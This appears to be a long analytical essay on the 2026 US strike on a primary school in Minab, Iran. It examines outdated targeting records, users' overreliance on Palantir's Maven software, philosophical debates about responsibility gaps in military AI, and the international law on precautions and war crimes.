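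The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts had to check thousands of records before the attack. They started with mobile targets and the sites most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites, and updated most of those before the bombing began. They left fixed sites for later and ran out of time. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of CNN's reporting, says that many targets on the strike list were based on information more than ten years old as a result.

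According to CNN's sources, the targeting system contained warnings that the information was years old and needed checking, and a senior officer had to approve a flagged target before it could go on the list. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

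Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional step in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The newspaper reports that Central Command did vet targets before the war. If the Minab site was vetted, officials missed a school that had been visible in satellite images for years.

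Another optional check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for this work, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, confirmed that cut to a Senate committee but said the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties. SAN, citing ProPublica, adds that officials later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

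Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the staff shortage and a decision to keep the team out of planning. A review would have had a reasonable chance of raising questions about the site, since these reviews include mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target.

Meanwhile, Maven sped up the rest of the work. Staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served an operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes.

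### The morning of the attack

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, the school's staff phoned parents to fetch their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. The Associated Press describes a father who collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven. They told him their own father was on his way, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

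Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times. Just Security counts three strikes, and the Associated Press could not establish the number. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. The Pentagon's records were therefore wrong about the school but at least partly right about the neighbouring buildings, which may have made the false entry easier to believe.

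Airwars, a research group in London, spent months identifying the dead and has named 157 people: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 members of the school's staff and five parents. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Airwars' count is probably more reliable because it consists of identified people.

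### The unpublished inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and that these pointed to an American strike. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) published the same preliminary finding.

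By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the formal inquiry was meant to replace that review, because agencies with a role in the strike should not investigate themselves. One of CNN's sources said the two could have run at the same time.

Cooper had assigned the inquiry to an Air Force general from outside his command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command kept it for further review. In May, Cooper told Congress that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. On 24 June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

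In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school had stayed on the list for years (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold back the findings until after the elections at the earliest. By early December, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published the report. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

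The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a House committee within 30 days of its completion, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. On 10 November, the House rejected eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth (Wittes, *Notes on the Failed Hegseth Impeachment Articles*, 2026). One of them accused him of ignoring laws on minimising civilian casualties and cited the Minab strike (The Korea Times, *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?*, 2026). UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

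Without the report, the public evidence for different parts of the story varies a good deal:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The building had become a school by about 2017. | Satellite images |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019, but the remark never reached the targeting database. | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Commanders approved targets despite warnings about old data. | Three unnamed CNN sources |
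| Central Command cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. | Admiral Cooper, speaking publicly |
| Nobody from that team reviewed the site. | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale data. | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| Identifying faults in the intelligence was not Palantir's job. | A statement from Palantir |

Several news organisations have independently reported that the records were outdated, though some may have spoken to the same people. Early accounts were less consistent. In March, one source told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list described the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later reports consistently referred to a naval facility. Pentagon sources may also want to share the blame with a supplier, which has an interest in avoiding it.

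### What Maven was supposed to do

According to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected it to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about potential targets. It is not clear why they expected this.

A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds Maven, said that neither the data in the system nor the job of finding faults in the intelligence was the company's responsibility, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of the software. Few people would dispute that Palantir is not responsible for the data, since the false entry came from the government's own database. The disagreement is over whether Maven should have detected the error.

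Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts partly supported the company, saying that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the information it puts into Maven. But they added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

Palantir's employees include former senior military officials, some of whom work at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa and keep the software running. If many people there believed that Maven checked its own data, some of Palantir's staff could have heard about it and corrected them. Nobody has reported whether Palantir's staff knew of this belief.

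After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven did not have these checks in February, which supports Palantir's account. But the company was able to build them within months, so the users' expectations had been realistic.

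CNN's report complicates the dispute because it describes a targeting system that did warn about old data. SAN links the old intelligence to MIDB and MARS and does not mention Maven. But the former official in the Reader Supported News article said that analysts build target databases on Maven, so the boundary between the systems is unclear.

The warnings may have stayed in the older databases. Someone looking at the Minab entry in Maven would then have seen nothing unusual and might have assumed it had passed a check. Or the warnings may have been visible in Maven too, and senior officers may have overridden them there. An officer's approval may also have removed the warning, so people who handled the target later never saw it. The inquiry should be able to establish which of these happened, probably from the system's logs.

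### Whether the software made an error

Nobody has reported a hardware fault or a bug in Maven. It received an entry that listed a school as a naval facility and, as far as anyone outside the Pentagon can tell, handled it like any other entry for a naval facility. Under Piccinini's distinction, Maven processed false data correctly. Its recommendation was still what Turing called an error of conclusion, because it presented a school as a military target.

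So Maven probably did not miscompute. It may still have failed to do its job, if that job included noticing stale data.

For those who think machines can be wrong only relative to human purposes, whether Maven made an error depends on whose purposes count. It made no error by Palantir's account of what it was for, but it failed to do what some of its users expected when it passed along the Minab entry without a warning.

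Turner's distinction between a theory and a specification applies here. If the users merely assumed that Maven checked the age of its data, they had a false theory about the software. Their expectation would carry more weight if someone with authority had adopted it, for example in a training manual or an order telling analysts to leave such checks to Maven. No such document has come to light. Palantir has the better case on the present evidence, but training material containing that instruction could change this.

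Someone who thinks that function sets the standard would look at why the military adopted Maven and kept using it. The known reasons are that it combined many sources of data and saved a great deal of time. Nothing in its public history shows that the military valued it for catching outdated records. On this view, Maven's failure to flag the school in February was not a malfunction. If it passed on the same entry without a warning today, that would probably be a malfunction, because Palantir has since added finding such problems to its functions.

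One could also describe Maven's function more broadly. Presumably it is meant to recommend real military targets, and on 28 February it recommended a school. This is closer to how most people would judge the case. But any system that depends on records will sometimes repeat errors in them, and a buyer who wants the system to check for errors has to ask for that. Floridi and colleagues propose testing whether a product does its job as well as people can *justifiably* expect, which raises the same dispute. The users' expectation that Maven would check its records is easier to justify if someone had told them that it did.

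Dewhurst's view that every supposed machine error is a person's mistake or a broken part fits Minab easily. Reviewers left a false entry in place for years, managers failed to connect the databases, and staff assumed that Maven was doing a check that it apparently did not do. These mistakes are enough to explain what happened without a software error.

However, some of what contributed to the strike was deliberate. Updating the records of missile sites first was a sensible way to use limited time. And if CNN's sources are right, commanders knew they were approving targets with old data and went ahead because they were in a hurry, choosing to accept a risk to whoever was in those buildings.

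The dispute over Maven also matters less if those sources are right. If Maven had flagged stale data as its users expected, it would have marked many of the first day's targets, because many of the records were old. Each flag would have meant that an entry needed checking, and commanders had already approved targets with warnings of that kind.

A more useful check would have compared the entry with other evidence about the site. The Los Angeles Times describes a proposal for software that checks targets against public sources such as Google Maps and refers anything odd to a person. The Pentagon introduced a similar project in June. The Minab school had its own website, and a check that found it could have alerted commanders that the naval facility on their list appeared to be a primary school. That warning is much harder to ignore than a note that the record is ten years old.

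## Whether anyone is responsible for an error nobody intended

Nobody has suggested that the people who planned the Minab strike wanted to kill schoolchildren. Meaning no harm is often a poor excuse. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light while reading a text message is still to blame. But some philosophers think that when a machine makes the error, there may be a "responsibility gap", in which blame seems due for the harm but nobody deserves it.

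The gap is a moral one, since legal liability doesn't always require blame.

### How a learning machine might leave nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) introduced the term in its title. It begins with how people usually divide blame between a machine's maker and its user. An operating manual gives users control over a device by explaining what it will do. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to expect candles to explode.

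A machine that keeps learning while people use it doesn't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system has changed its own settings since it was new. Nobody in the building set it to leave him there. The mistake isn't a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

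Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He asked who should stand trial for the bombing if the aircraft had not malfunctioned and its orders were clear.

The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it will make choices they could not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders no longer determine what it does.

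The machine is the remaining candidate for blame. To blame it, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires a kind of suffering that could move others to sympathy or remorse. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, so an army that built such machines to spare its soldiers would have to worry about the machines too.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

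1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who build and use a learning machine do not have enough control over what it does, and cannot foresee it.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame any of them for some of the harm it causes.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So some harms leave nobody to blame.

Matthias thought that society would not give up learning machines and would have to find some other way to deal with the gap. Sparrow is stricter, and holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because an army that kills without accepting responsibility treats its enemies like vermin. He accepts that accidents will sometimes make this impossible, but thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers,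 who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but who are too young to bear the blame.

The second step is the weakest. Matthias shows that the makers and users of learning machines lose some control, but they may still keep enough to deserve blame, and most of his critics think they often do.

### Whether the argument applies to advice

Sparrow accepted that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to abandon the requirement because it slows them down. He added that a version of the problem remains when people rely on information from a machine. In his example, a fighter pilot's display marks nearby aircraft as friendly or hostile. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame.

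Matthias also doubted that a human checker would help. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the program. People cannot properly supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow.

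Still, a decision support system leaves people with more control than Matthias's lift does, because someone approves the strike and could have refused. But the approver may not be able to foresee a particular error, because some of the recommendations are probably wrong and nothing on the screen shows which ones.

Learning matters less here than it did in Matthias's argument. An army can turn off a system's learning before putting it into service, and passing on an outdated record of a school required no learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that complicated organisations can leave nobody to blame even without software that learns.

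Sparrow's own account seems to exempt most of today's targeting software from his argument. He says that if a thing with little or no autonomy contributes to a death, any responsibility lies with whoever put it in a position to do so. A program that sorts database entries surely has very little autonomy in his sense. His argument is much stronger against a future machine with something like aims of its own than against a tool that ranks buildings.

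The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most theories share: a person must have helped cause the outcome, been able to consider the consequences, and been free to act differently. It also describes a case in which information from a machine affected people's ability to consider the consequences. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby American warships had identified it correctly, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the cruiser's advanced Aegis system had given its crew better information.

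The captains' mistake is understandable, but they can still be criticized for it. They had the right answer and were free to report it. Relying on a machine weakens the case for blaming someone only as far as the reliance was reasonable, and it is less reasonable when the person has evidence that the machine is wrong.

### Answering for a risk

A common reply to the gap argument uses the artillery comparison that Sparrow rejected. On this view, a commander who uses an unpredictable system is accountable for exposing people to the danger of being wrongly picked out, even though the commander does not control which people the system picks. Likewise, someone who fires a gun into a crowd with eyes shut is responsible for a resulting death despite not having chosen the victim.

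A machine's error rate seems relevant to who is responsible for its errors, even though it doesn't show which cases will go wrong. People rarely have guarantees, and they often blame one another for taking bad risks. If a supplier says that one target in fifty will be a mistake, a commander who plans a thousand strikes should expect about twenty wrongful ones. The commander can decide whether to accept them without knowing in advance which strikes they will be. Matthias rejects a similar argument in a footnote, where he writes that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work.

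The reply shows that somebody has to answer for the decision, but not that somebody is to blame. A surgeon whose patient dies in an operation that kills one patient in a hundred owes the family an explanation, yet may have done nothing wrong. Likewise, a commander who took a reasonable risk with a well-tested system could owe the victims' relatives an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving punishment.

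It is also hard to hold people responsible for a risk that nobody has measured. But this would not excuse officers who lowered Lavender's threshold without a new check, since they could have ordered one. A junior reviewer who receives a list of names with no error rate is in a different position. So the reply applies best to the people who choose a system and its settings, and less well to those who process its output.

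Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm, in which case no blame is missing, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's risk was morally acceptable. A practical advantage is that people can ask this question before anyone has died.

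### Dividing responsibility among many people

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine separately, and finds a reason to excuse each. But a military operation seldom depends on one person. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Armies routinely divide responsibility between the soldier who carries out an order and the officers who gave it, trained the soldier and supplied the equipment.

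Dividing responsibility among many people can make it hard to tell who is responsible for an error. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Its software had errors, its makers had tested it inadequately and exaggerated its reliability, and the people who should have followed up early accident reports did so poorly. One operator had grown used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person.

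An inquiry may fail to find out who did what, or it may find out and conclude that nobody's part was bad enough to deserve much blame. Better records would help only in the first case. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two more precise concepts should replace it, "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

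Responsibility for Minab has been hard to assign so far, mostly because information is lacking. If the anonymous accounts are right, many people could have acted differently, including the commanders who approved targets despite warnings about old data.

### Three reviewers and a voting rule

Sometimes the way an organisation makes decisions guarantees that no individual could have prevented the harm. Suppose three officers review each target in turn, and each can see the earlier decisions. A strike goes ahead unless at least two of them object. All three approve a strike on a building that turns out to be a clinic.

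Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give a definition that can be applied to this case. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and that person had a choice that would have prevented it, whatever the people after them did. For person number i out of n:

Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here γ means that the strike stops, ¬γ means that it goes ahead, and vᵢ is what person i decides. The symbol ∃ means "there is a choice" and ∀ means "for every choice". Decisions made before person i's stay as they actually were.

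By this definition, none of the three reviewers is responsible for the strike. The third could not have stopped it, because the other two had already approved. The second could have objected, but the third might still have approved. The first could have stopped it only if at least one of the others had also objected.

Jiang and Naumov then ask who is responsible for the gap. They call this second-order responsibility and assign it to anyone who could have ensured that somebody would be responsible for the harm if it happened. If the second reviewer had objected, the third would have had the deciding vote and would have been responsible for approving the strike. So the first and second reviewers could each have prevented the gap, but by the third reviewer's turn it was too late.

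| Who approves | Responsible for the strike | Responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Nobody | First and second reviewers |
| First and second only | Nobody | First and second reviewers |
| First and third only | Third reviewer | No gap |
| Second and third only | Second and third reviewers | No gap |

The analysis can also include the commander who wrote the voting rule, who acts before the reviewers. Suppose the commander could have let a single objection stop a strike. That rule would not have guaranteed the clinic's safety, since all three reviewers might still have approved the strike. But each could have stopped it alone, so each would have been responsible for it. The commander could therefore have prevented the gap in responsibility, and shares second-order responsibility with the first two reviewers.

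Jiang and Naumov deal only with decisions made in turn. If the reviewers voted without seeing one another's votes, the commander would bear more responsibility under the same test. No reviewer could then be sure of stopping the strike or of giving a colleague the deciding vote. Only the commander could have prevented the gap, by choosing a different rule.

Jiang and Naumov also prove that when n people act in turn, and at least one combination of their choices would avoid the harm, somebody is responsible at some order no higher than n. If three reviewers act in turn and could have avoided the harm, at least one of them is therefore responsible at the first, second or third order. However, third-order responsibility for an air strike might not mean much to the victims' families.

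A larger problem is that the definition depends only on what people could have done, not on what they knew. Under it, a reviewer who saw ambulances outside the clinic is no more responsible than one whose evidence all pointed to a barracks. Even if all three reviewers saw the ambulances and approved the strike anyway, none of them would be responsible for it. That can't be right as an account of blame, because each would have knowingly approved an attack on a clinic, and the fact that the other two would have outvoted her is a poor defence.

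The definition relies on the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for this principle, but he stated it in 1969 in order to attack it. Under another approach, blame falls on the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, which here means any two of the three reviewers. Jiang and Naumov worry that the group's members would blame one another. Their own approach is more useful for examining procedures than for judging people, because it identifies voting rules under which everyone can truthfully say that they could not have stopped the strike alone.

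### Unpredictable brilliance

According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from the Pentagon institute DKI APCSS, the ethical problem with military AI is that its behaviour may not be predictable enough. Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making* that much of AI's military advantage will come from its unpredictability.

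Simpson's example is a 2016 match at the board game Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The program's 37th move in the second game astonished the expert commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later analysis suggested that the move had won the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance", and expects software that recommends military plans to show it too.

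Suppose such software recommends sending a tank into a town where an army would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets, so the plan looks reckless. The software may have calculated that there are almost certainly no enemy infantry nearby, and that a tank could seize a vital bridge before the enemy finishes digging in. But the commander cannot see the calculation. If she follows the advice and it is bad, soldiers may die for a reason nobody can explain. If she rejects it, she can defend her decision by accepted military principles, but she may lose an advantage that would have decided the battle.

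Training with the system would give her some idea of its reliability, but not a complete one, because a real enemy adapts and the most valuable advice may be the kind nobody has tested. Simpson adds that a surprising plan usually moves danger from some soldiers to others, who may never find out.

Simpson concludes that responsibility will shift from commanders to the people and institutions that approve these systems and regulate their use. In his view, a commander who follows the guidance on when to use a system is not to blame if its advice turns out badly and, by the same reasoning, deserves no praise if it wins the battle, even when the advice is unsurprising. He thinks somebody will always be responsible, but sometimes nobody will be blameworthy, because the expected benefits justified the risk to innocent people.

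This argument is more convincing for battle plans than for targets. Nobody can check beforehand whether a daring plan will work, but an analyst with a recent photograph can often check whether a building is a school. A commander who takes a brilliant plan on trust may have an excuse if it fails, but she has none for leaving its targets unchecked when there was time to check them.

The comparison with Go also leaves out that people have to choose the software's goal. Simpson notes that AlphaGo's designers chose to have it maximise its chance of winning and ignore the margin of victory. That choice hardly matters in Go, but in war someone has to decide how much weight the software gives to the lives of its own side's soldiers and to those of civilians. If it recommends a brilliant plan that kills hundreds of civilians because its goal left out their deaths, the people who set that goal bear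 considerable responsibility, however unpredictable the plan was.

### Whether a gap would be a problem

Simpson and Vincent Müller had earlier defended autonomous weapons by comparing them to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for autonomous weapons only if civilians face less risk than they would from an army without such weapons, and the risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

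Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this argument comes close to assuming its own conclusion. Everyone can agree that nobody is to blame once people have taken reasonable care, but they disagree about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges.

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a survey of the debate, separates those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept them but aren't very concerned. The philosopher Daniel Tigard is one of the doubters, and his 2021 article is titled "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap". *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) accepts that autonomous systems create gaps but argues that they need not be a problem. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

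Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs's position makes no sense. Champagne argues that calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is missing, so a gap that troubles nobody is like a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may well be right about what "gap" means, but Königs could drop the word and still say that some harms leave nobody to blame, and that people should learn to live with this.

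In some cases, nobody is at fault for an error and the public bears the cost. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a Mars rover because a sandstorm hides a hole and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

A mistaken air strike is more like a deliberate killing than like the collapse of a bridge, which nobody built to hurt people. When an army bombs the wrong house, somebody meant to destroy that house and perhaps to kill whoever was inside, and was mistaken only about who they were. The relatives of the dead can reasonably ask for that person's reasons, as Sparrow insists, which they couldn't do after a landslide. Everyone may have taken proper care, but the army should have to show that they did.

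### Four gaps instead of one

Much of this dispute concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can also weaken other kinds of responsibility, and distinguish four responsibility gaps. The examples in this table are imaginary.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | A strike hits a clinic, and everyone involved has a good excuse. |
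| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | An officer cannot tell a colleague why the software put a certain house at the top of the list. |
| Public accountability | Explanations from officials to a body that can question and judge them | A parliament asks how the army chose its targets, and the ministry replies that the method is its supplier's secret. |
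| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | Engineers assume that analysts check the data, and analysts assume that the software does. |

Their "moral accountability" is broader than accountability in the usual sense, since it includes explanations between friends or colleagues who have no power to punish each other. It matters even when nobody has done anything wrong. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she thinks he is ill, even when the diagnosis is correct.

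An argument that closes one of these gaps can leave the others open. If a commander accepts all the blame for using an unpredictable system, there is no culpability gap. But if a bereaved father asks why the army bombed his house and not the one next door, the commander may only be able to tell him that the system gave his house a higher score.

DKI APCSS is more hopeful about explanation. It argues that people's decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas software can record what information it processed and which options it rejected. The commander is still responsible, and the record provides the evidence needed to hold the commander to account. For a system like Maven, such a record could improve on an officer's memory by showing whether a warning appeared on the screen and who dismissed it, even if nobody could explain how the software arrived at a particular score.

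A record helps the public only if someone outside the army can see it, or at least see what investigators concluded from it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how governments shift decisions to data analysts and private contractors, whose work is harder for the public to examine. An army can also avoid public accountability without AI, as the Pentagon has done over Minab by not publishing a report.

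Active responsibility concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong, so it is easy to miss in an argument about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that preventing her product's harmful effects is not her job. They also describe soldiers who know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. A clearer rule might help the manager, but the soldiers already know their duty and need time to train and superiors who will accept a refusal.

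Before the Minab strike, people were reportedly confused about whether Maven checked its own data, which seems to have been a gap of this kind. Blaming someone afterwards would not have got the record checked.

### The nearest person to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the operator closest to the accident, even if that person had little control over it. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and those responsible for it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

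As an extreme example, Simpson imagines a future version of Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships against missiles. The gun must shoot down 1,000 drones in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. She formally approves 200 shots a second but has no time to judge any of them. Simpson says that making her liable for mistakes might suit the military, which could then avoid responsibility, but that it would be exploitative.

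The Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had more control than Simpson's gunner. Twenty seconds may be too short to discover that a man is a baker, so it would be unfair to blame the officer for every such error as if he had investigated properly. But he knew how little he was checking, and he may be to blame for continuing to approve bombings on that basis, depending on what he could have done about it. The superiors who set or tolerated the pace are at least as responsible.

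Sparrow saw that it would wrong a commander if the army punished her for what she could not control, and wrong the victims if nobody answered for their deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing the philosopher John Danaher, add that a lack of culprits can make people more eager to find a scapegoat. A rule that a human must approve every target could make this worse, because everyone would know in advance whom to blame, even though the rule doesn't give that person the time or information to find a mistake.

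Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque medical AI, propose that people should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. In an army, this would work best for senior officers, who choose the systems and decide how many people check the results. Unlike a reviewer who becomes responsible only after a strike, a general who agrees before a war to answer for a system's mistakes has a strong reason to ask for its error rate and enough authority to delay its use until someone has measured it.

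## What the law asks of operators, commanders, states and suppliers

Software has no duties under international law. When an officer approves a wrong recommendation, a court or inquiry can examine the people who planned and approved the attack, their superiors, their state and, to a limited extent, the company that supplied the system. The legal test differs for each, so a state can break the law by carrying out a strike even if no one committed a crime.

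Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States ratified the Conventions but signed the Protocol without ratifying it. However, many of the Protocol's rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. Kumar (2026) notes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the United States accepts the general rule on precautions in attack as custom. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

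### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, people who plan or approve an attack must make every feasible check that the target is not civilian. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable with the time, information and resources available. An officer with one minute to stop a rocket launch can lawfully check less than an officer who has planned a strike for weeks.

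Targeting software can make more checks feasible. If a program can compare every entry on a target list with a recent photograph in a few minutes, an army that has the program but doesn't use it has a weaker excuse for failing to notice that a target is a school. But the software's recommendation is not itself a check. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, suggests that legal officers ask whether a target is lawful based on the evidence held independently of the AI. An officer who can't answer that question has probably done little to verify the target.

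Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with Article 57, because the building was a fixed site and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school. The United States chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day, so it could have left unchecked buildings for later. This weakens the planners' best defence, which is that they ran out of time.

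Which precautions are feasible also depends on a commander's rank. Kumar cites commentators who point out that a senior commander can take precautions that a junior one has no authority to order. A captain given ten minutes to review a list might comply with Article 57 even if the general who set the schedule does not.

Governments disagree about how much an attacker needs to know. According to Kumar, Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Netherlands and France think the duty requires accurate intelligence about protected sites and civilians' daily movements. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires a good-faith judgement based on the information available at the time. Since 2023, it has also required forces to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. That presumption might not have saved the school, because the available information included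 a database entry that listed it as a naval facility.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that planners' failure to configure their software properly would itself breach the duty, because, she says, such platforms also let users choose their data sources and have functions that flag old data. If Maven lacked these checks in February, as seems likely, any breach lay in relying on the system without them.

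Failing to take feasible precautions violates the laws of war, but it isn't automatically a war crime. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor also has to show a guilty state of mind.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

Lawyers call the required state of mind the mental element. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, it is normally intent and knowledge. The crime in the Statute that comes closest to Minab is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", which requires the attackers to know that the object is civilian.

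An honest mistake of fact can therefore be a complete defence under Article 32 if it negates the mental element of the crime. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. The Soviet pursuit he had expected never came, but the judges assessed his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him. An officer who believed the database entry for Minab could make a similar argument. Just Security concludes that, if nobody in the targeting chain knew the building was a school, the case falls well short of the Rome Statute's standard.

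The defence is weaker if recklessness is enough for a war crime. A reckless attacker knows there is a serious risk of hitting civilians and takes it without justification. Kumar cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought a court could convict someone who shelled a town at high and unjustifiable risk to its civilians, even if the attacker did not intend to kill them. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded troops besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully.

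The US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. After American aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, US military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules. They decided this was not a war crime because the term typically applies only to intentional acts. As Kumar notes, the American reading would not protect anyone from an international court that applied the wider one.

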